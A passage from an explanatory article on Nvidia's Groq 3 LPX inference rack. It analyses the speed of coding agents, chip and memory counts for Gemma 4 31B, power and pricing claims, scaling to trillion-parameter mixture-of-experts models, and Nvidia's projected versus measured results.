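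Gemma also often fails to edit files correctly. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that 37% of its edit attempts failed with reasoning on, and 78% with reasoning off. Qwen3.6-27B, a slightly smaller model, had a failure rate of 1.5% with reasoning on.

Speed could compensate by allowing more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

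1 − (1 − q)^k

The illustrative session takes 2 hours 27 minutes at 60 tokens per second. LPX could finish 13 such sessions in that time, one after another. A model that succeeds in 10% of sessions would then have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that succeeds in 1% would have only a 12% chance, and extra attempts would not help a model that cannot solve the problem.

A model that misunderstands a bug will often misunderstand it again, so real attempts are not independent. A person or an automatic check must also identify the correct attempt. Repetition therefore suits tasks with a quick, reliable automatic check, such as making a failing test pass without breaking the others. It works much less well for a vague feature request, because a developer would have to read 13 versions.

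The time tools take to run also limits the number of attempts. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, three Qwen models of different sizes all took between 6.0 and 7.2 steps per minute. The smallest generated text faster, but it took more, shorter steps and still spent 70% of its time running code.

A better use of LPX's speed may be to let the model reason longer before each step. On a set of data-analytics tasks, Gemma averaged 109 turns with reasoning off and 18 with it on. Reasoning adds tokens, but LPX generates them in very little time, and each avoided turn saves a tool call and a wait for the first token. The extra reasoning would not make Gemma a leading model, however.

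### Fast coding models already in use

Developers had fast coding models before LPX. In October 2025, the coding-tool maker Windsurf released SWE-1.5, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that ran on Cerebras hardware at up to 950 tokens per second. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, also on Cerebras, at 1,000 tokens per second, and soon raised its speed to more than 1,200. At 1,200 tokens per second, the illustrative session takes 15 minutes. Developers could get most of the reduction from hours to minutes six months before Nvidia's announcement, using a model built for coding.

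Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so its users also trade quality for speed. The programmer Simon Willison, in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*, asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Spark was much faster, but the full model drew a far better pelican. One drawing from each model is weak evidence of how well they program. Despite the worse drawing, Willison expected Spark to be very useful for hands-on work, because a developer who gets an answer immediately can keep concentrating and try the next idea.

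Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 instead runs the stronger model 2.5 times as fast. If the normal speed is 60 tokens per second, the illustrative session would take 64 minutes in fast mode. That is better than an 11-minute session with a weaker model if the task is difficult and only the stronger model can complete it.

Although Cerebras sells speed, it warns that Spark can produce thousands of lines of code a minute and that reviewing them becomes the bottleneck. It recommends using Spark as a pair programmer, in one session or at most three, instead of handing tasks to many agents at once. Nvidia's announcement, by contrast, describes long autonomous runs.

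Zhu and colleagues found that developers' reading, thinking and absences took 64% of session time, even with every pause capped at one hour, while generation took 14.5%. If those pauses stayed the same, instant generation would shorten a session by about a seventh. Faster generation might also shorten the pauses, since some developers probably leave because the agent is slow. Chieng argues that programmers learned to write huge prompts and run many agents in parallel because models were slow, and that smaller changes and frequent checks work better with fast models.

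## What does the speed cost in chips, power and money, and does it hold for larger models?

At least 68 LP30 chips are needed to hold Gemma 4 31B and a 100,000-token context at 8 bits per weight, and about 142 at 16 bits. A single GPU can hold both the model and the context. Nobody has published the cost per token at the LPX's speed, and Nvidia's figures for LPX with models of a trillion parameters or more are projections.

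### Counting the chips

Each LP30 holds 500 MB, so the number of chips depends mainly on how many bits each weight takes up. At 8 bits, Tom's Hardware calculates, the weights need about 62 LPUs. At 16 bits they take twice the space, 62 GB, which needs 124 chips, or just under half the rack. (Google DeepMind's own count is slightly higher, at 64 GB.)

Press accounts of the benchmark put the number of chips at 64. Rounding 62 up to whole trays also gives 64, whether a tray has eight chips or 16. Nvidia's technical post gives neither a chip count nor a number format, so 64 may be an estimate of the minimum rather than the size of the machine that Artificial Analysis tested.

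With 8-bit weights, 64 chips would be slightly too few to hold the KV cache for 100,000 tokens. The chips hold 32 GB, and the weights take 31 GB. The cache takes about 3 GB in its most compact form and 9 GB at 16 bits without Google's space-saving design. A 10,000-token cache would just fit in the remaining gigabyte if stored at 8 bits.

| Weights | KV cache for 100,000 tokens | Total | LP30s needed | Share of a rack |
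|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, 15.5 GB | 3 GB | 18.5 GB | 37 | 14% |
| 8-bit, 31 GB | 3 GB | 34 GB | 68 | 27% |
| 8-bit, 31 GB | 9 GB | 40 GB | 80 | 31% |
| 16-bit, 62 GB | 9 GB | 71 GB | 142 | 55% |

These are minimums, because the chips also need space for intermediate results and for a drafter, if Nvidia used one.

The figure of 64 could still be right if Nvidia stored some weights at fewer than 8 bits, but that would be hard to reconcile with its statement that the configuration lost no precision. It could also be right if part of the cache was outside the LPUs. The rack's DDR5 memory has enough room, but at 1,300 passes per second, fetching the missing 2 GB on every pass would require 2.6 TB per second, and a DDR5 module supplies only tens of gigabytes per second.

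Nvidia expects the speed to hold at longer contexts because of "low-latency access to SRAM across the rack", which suggests that the cache was in SRAM. The test therefore probably used more than 64 chips, and more than half the rack if the weights were at 16 bits. If GPUs instead held the cache and computed the attention, the LPUs needed only the feed-forward weights, which take up about 21 GB at 8 bits and fit on 42 chips.

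### Is a wafer one chip?

The same press accounts compare the 64 LPUs with one or two Cerebras wafers. By that count, Nvidia used at least 32 times as many chips to run four times as fast, which makes Cerebras look far more efficient.

Comparing the number of chips is not very informative, because a Cerebras wafer is so large. It measures 46,225 square millimetres and has 44 GB of SRAM, as much as 88 LP30s. One wafer can hold Gemma 4 31B at 8 bits with its 100,000-token cache, and two can hold it at 16 bits. The uncertainty over one wafer or two may therefore also be due to the missing information about the precision of the weights.

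Silicon area is a better basis for comparing the designs. Nvidia's posts on LPX do not give the size of an LP30, but standard lithography equipment cannot print a single chip larger than about 858 square millimetres. If each LP30 is a single piece of silicon, 68 of them cover at most 58,000 square millimetres, or 1.3 Cerebras wafers. At 16 bits, 142 LP30s cover at most 122,000 square millimetres, or 1.3 times the area of two wafers. At equal precision, LPX therefore needs at most about a third more silicon than Cerebras for the same model and context, and it served its one user four times as fast.

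That would favour Nvidia if both machines had been serving one user, but Cerebras' 870 tokens per second came from a shared endpoint that was also serving other customers. With four users at that speed, the endpoint would have matched LPX's entire output, and with ten it would have produced two and a half times as much. Comparing the two systems' efficiency requires the total throughput of each, as well as its chip count or silicon area.

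Racks are also a poor unit, because the test may have used only part of one. A data-centre operator with a fixed electricity supply cares most about tokens per watt, and a customer about the price of a million tokens. Either measure is fair only at a stated speed per user, because almost any system uses less energy and costs less per token when it serves many people slowly.

### Power

Nvidia's product page for LPX lists neither the rack's power draw nor its price, so nobody can calculate tokens per watt from the August result. SRAM probably saves energy, though. Groq (2024) put the energy needed to fetch a bit at about 6 picojoules from HBM and 0.3 from on-chip SRAM. The paper describes an earlier LPU, and newer HBM may use less energy.

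At 8 bits per weight, one pass through Gemma 4 31B reads about 248 billion bits. By Groq's figures, this takes 1.5 joules from a GPU's HBM and 0.07 joules from an LPU's SRAM. But a GPU can share one read across a batch, so when it serves 20 users at once, it uses about as much energy per user to read weights as an LPU serving one. SRAM therefore saves the most energy per user when a few users each need very fast output, which is the market Nvidia is targeting with LPX.

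Reading the weights at 1,300 passes per second would also take only about 100 watts, a small part of what LPX, a liquid-cooled rack of 256 processors, consumes. Most of the power must go to arithmetic, the links between chips, and circuits that draw current even when idle, as they are most of the time with one user. Groq's paper equates ten times better energy efficiency with roughly ten times lower operating costs, but that leaves out the purchase price of the chips.

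In September 2026, Nvidia published a post on power whose title credits LPX's efficiency to deterministic execution. ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips explains part of the mechanism. When a chip suddenly works harder, its supply voltage dips, which engineers call droop. Too deep a dip causes errors, so designers normally run chips at a higher voltage than they need, which wastes power. The LPX schedule shows when each chip will need more current, so the system can request it from the power regulators ahead of time. According to ServeTheHome, this reduces droop by 60%. The software also spreads work across each chip to avoid hot spots that would force the chip to slow down.

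Suppose a chip needs 0.75 volts and its designers add 0.05 volts to allow for droop. Cutting that allowance by 60% would lower the supply from 0.80 to 0.77 volts. Power rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so this would save about 7%. That saving would be useful across a data centre, but it is far too small to explain the multiples in Nvidia's marketing.

Those multiples depend on the speed at which Nvidia makes the comparison. At Hot Chips, it plotted tokens per second per watt against tokens per second per user. Rubin GPUs on their own produce the most tokens per watt at low speeds, and their efficiency falls steeply as the speed per user rises. Adding LPUs extends the curve to higher speeds but lowers total efficiency. ServeTheHome concludes that GPUs are still the most efficient choice when only total throughput matters.

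LPX can therefore be much more efficient than GPUs at one speed and less efficient at another. In the SemiAnalysis measurements, each GPU's total output fell about 30-fold as the speed per user rose from 25 to 260 tokens per second. A machine 30 times as efficient as that GPU at 260 tokens per second would be about as efficient as the GPU running at 25.

### Many users on one rack

Memory limits how many people can share an LPX rack, because all their KV caches have to fit in the SRAM that the weights leave free. With everything at 16 bits, a rack has 66 GB left after loading Gemma 4 31B, enough for seven users with 100,000 tokens each. With 8-bit weights and the most compact cache, it has room for 32 such users.

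A single Rubin GPU, with 288 GB of HBM, has room for 25 such users at 16 bits and 85 in the compact form. It would serve them far more slowly, but it can hold about three times as many in memory as the whole LPX rack.

The LPX limit applies to agents generating at the same moment. While an agent waits for a test to finish, the system could move its cache to the rack's 12 TB of DDR5 and give the space to another agent. Many more agents could then share the rack, but the system would have to move several gigabytes whenever one resumed. Nvidia has not said how well this works.

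At the August speed, one user generating nonstop for a year would receive about 108 billion tokens. At Cerebras' preview price for the same model, $1.49 per million output tokens, that would bring in about $161,000. A rack serving 32 such users with no loss of speed, which is optimistic, would earn about $5.2 million a year. Actual income would be lower because real agents pause for tools and people, though customers also pay for input. To charge ordinary prices for a small model, an operator would have to fill the rack with users and accept lower speeds.

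### The prices Nvidia assumes

Nvidia expects operators to charge much more than that for fast tokens from larger models. Its product page divides the market into five tiers, with prices per million tokens.

| Tier | Price | Model | Cached context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen-3, 235 billion parameters | 32,000 tokens |
| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 128,000 |
| High | $6 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 128,000 |
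| Premium | $45 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 |
| Ultra | $150 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 |

Nvidia claims that adding LPX to Vera Rubin brings ten times more revenue per watt, a projection based on these prices and estimated throughput. The Ultra tier costs 25 times as much as the High tier for a model of the same size, although the context is longer. An operator could therefore sell a tenth as many Ultra tokens as High tokens and still earn 2.5 times as much. Revenue can rise sharply without a gain in throughput if enough customers will pay $45 or $150.

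Some developers might pay $150 per million tokens for faster output. The average request that Zhu and colleagues logged produced about 4,800 tokens, which would cost 72 cents at that price and 3 cents at $6 per million. If the expensive tier ran at LPX's August speed, it would save about 1.2 minutes on that request compared with today's coding services. The developer would pay about 58 cents for each minute saved, or $35 an hour. That is less than many programmers earn, so it could be worth buying for someone who is sitting and waiting. It would not be worthwhile for a developer who had moved on to other work, or who could get 870 tokens per second elsewhere and wait only four seconds longer than with LPX.

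The calculation is generous to LPX, because Nvidia has not shown it running a model of that size at anything like the August speed.

### Models that outgrow the rack

Gemma 4 31B fits in one LPX rack with memory to spare, but the models that professional developers would most want to speed up do not fit. A mixture-of-experts model reads only a few of its experts for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to be in memory. The table shows how much memory the weights alone need.

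| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | LP30s at 4 bits | Racks at 4 bits | Racks at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1,000 | 4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 1,600 | 7 | 13 |
| Nvidia's hypothetical GPT-OSS 2T | 2 trillion | 1,000 GB | 2,000 | 8 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 2,800 | 11 | 22 |

One Vera Rubin NVL72 has nearly 21 TB of HBM and could hold any of these models several times over. LPX can grow to meet the demand. Tom's Hardware reports that the design scales past 1,000 LPUs, and Nvidia's speakers at Hot Chips described thousands working as one. But every added rack raises the cost and makes some of the data travel farther.

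Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to run on a schedule that the compiler fixes in advance. A dense model uses the same weights for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model selects experts for each token as it runs, so the compiler cannot determine beforehand which chips will have work to do. ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia has to reconcile static scheduling with these dynamic workloads. Reserving time for every expert that might be needed would be one solution, but it would leave many chips idle.

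The number of parameters active per token is less of a problem, since it is often close to Gemma's total.

### Three ways to share the work with GPUs

Nvidia addresses the shortage of memory by connecting LPX to Vera Rubin NVL72. Its technical post describes three arrangements, which differ in what each rack does and what data must pass between the racks.

| Arrangement | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Groq 3 LPX | What crosses | How often |
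|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill-decode disaggregation | Processes the input | Generates all the output | The KV cache | Once per turn |
| Attention-FFN disaggregation | Computes attention and holds the KV cache | Runs the feed-forward layers | Intermediate results for each token | Once per full-attention layer |
| External drafter | Runs the large model and checks the draft | Runs a small draft model | Draft tokens and the positions of rejected ones | Once per draft |

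In prefill-decode disaggregation, the simplest arrangement, the GPUs process the prompt and send the finished cache to LPX, which then works alone until the end of the turn. For Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens, the cache is up to 9 GB. Sending 9 GB at an illustrative 100 GB per second would take 0.09 seconds. LPX could generate about 300 tokens in that time, more than a typical step in a coding session produces. If LPX kept the earlier cache between turns, the GPUs would need to send only the part for the new tokens.

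Speed depends most on LPX in this arrangement, because no GPU takes part in decoding. The arrangement also needs the most SRAM, since LPX has to hold all the weights and every active user's cache. It suits a model like Gemma, but a two-trillion-parameter model would need at least eight racks, not counting cache.

In attention-FFN (feed-forward network) disaggregation, the GPUs keep the cache in their much larger memory and compute the attention. They send the result to LPX, which runs the feed-forward part and sends its output back. daily.dev's *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* adds that Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates the two. For a model as wide as Gemma, each transfer is only about 11 KB per token, but LPX and the GPUs must exchange data many times for every token.

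Nvidia says the exchange happens once per full-attention layer, which is a layer that attends to the whole context. Ten of Gemma's 60 layers are of this kind. LPX would presumably handle attention in the other 50 itself, because their caches are small. In a model with 60 full-attention layers, if each round trip took 10 microseconds, the exchanges would add 600 microseconds to each pass. That alone would limit the system to about 1,700 passes per second. Nvidia's product page describes the latency between the racks as near zero but gives no number.

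Nvidia keeps both racks busy by dividing requests into small groups called micro-batches. The GPUs compute attention for one group while LPX runs the feed-forward layers for another, and then they swap groups. This raises total throughput but doesn't shorten the wait for any one user, because each token still has to go back and forth between the GPUs and LPX.

Moving the cache to the GPUs frees SRAM and allows long contexts and many users. It does much less to reduce the number of LPX racks, because in a large mixture-of-experts model the experts are in the feed-forward layers and make up most of the parameters. Storing a full set of experts for a two-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would still take close to eight racks.

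The external drafter needs the least LPX hardware, because LPX runs only the small model. Each rack keeps the cache for its own model, so almost no data moves between racks. One LPX rack could hold the drafter even if the large model had several trillion parameters.

In this arrangement, though, the GPUs set the pace. Suppose the large model needs 10 milliseconds per pass, which would give 100 tokens per second without drafting. LPX drafts eight tokens at its August speed, which takes 2.3 milliseconds, and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80%. The average round then yields

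(1 − 0.8⁹) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 4.3 tokens

in 12.3 milliseconds, or about 350 tokens per second. If LPX drafted instantly and the large model accepted every guess, the speed would be 900. Users would see a large improvement over 100, but they would not get 3,431, because a faster drafter cannot shorten the GPUs' own pass.

### Projections and measurements

Nvidia has published no measurements of any of these arrangements on a large model. Its technical post includes a curve for a two-trillion-parameter model running on Vera Rubin NVL72 and LPX together, but Nvidia labels the curve a projection. The model, GPT-OSS 2T, is a hypothetical version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with about 17 times as many parameters.

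Projections are more reliable for LPX than for most hardware because the compiler schedules each operation with a known duration. This advantage shrinks when GPUs help generate every token, because the timing of both the GPUs and their connection to LPX varies.

Nvidia's most prominent projection is that LPX and Vera Rubin NVL72 together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models. The opening summary of its launch post gives no baseline, but according to daily.dev, the comparison is with GB200 NVL72, an older rack of GPUs, at 400 tokens per second per user.

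GB200, the baseline system, predates both GB300 and Vera Rubin, so some of the gain must come from newer GPUs and not from LPX. Comparing Vera Rubin NVL72 with and without LPX at the same speed would show what LPX adds. The speed used in the comparison, 400 tokens per second, is less than an eighth of the August result. At that speed, the illustrative coding session of 100 steps would take 29 minutes instead of 11. This is still much better than the 2 hours 27 minutes of an ordinary service, so a large model could still deliver the promised "minutes versus hours" without matching the speed record.

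Nvidia reports that, without LPX, Vera Rubin NVL72 achieved a 30-fold gain in throughput per megawatt on AgentX and a cost per token up to 35 times lower than on GB300 NVL72. The workload had about 140,000 tokens of context, according to a chart in StorageReview's article. These measured results are easy to mistake for the LPX result because the numbers are similar and Nvidia published them alongside the LPX announcement.

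| Result | Hardware | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt, trillion-parameter models | Vera Rubin NVL72 and LPX | GB200 NVL72 | Projection |
| Speed and efficiency curve for GPT-OSS 2T | Vera Rubin NVL72 and LPX | Vera Rubin NVL72 alone | Projection |
| Up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Nvidia's test on AgentX |
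| Up to 35 times lower cost per token, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Nvidia's test on AgentX |

New GPUs and software alone produced the measured 30-fold efficiency gain at 160 tokens per second. The projected 35-fold gain for the combined system is therefore weak evidence of how much the LPUs contribute, although the two comparisons use different speeds, models and baselines.

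No measured result for a large model on LPX seems to have appeared since August. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia said that further models and the performance of LPX paired with NVL72 were still to come. Two weeks later, Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX Accelerates Agentic Inference* still described the pairing as something Nvidia "plans". Nvidia's list of posts on LPX has only two later entries up to mid-November. One is the post on power, and the other covers the MLPerf Endpoints results, which came from GPU systems.

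The closest independent evidence is the 549 tokens per second that Groq's previous-generation chips reached on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model. Groq's approach can therefore handle a large model of this kind spread over many chips. The LP30 should do better because it has more memory and much faster links, but Maverick is less than half the size of the smallest model in Nvidia's trillion-parameter claims.
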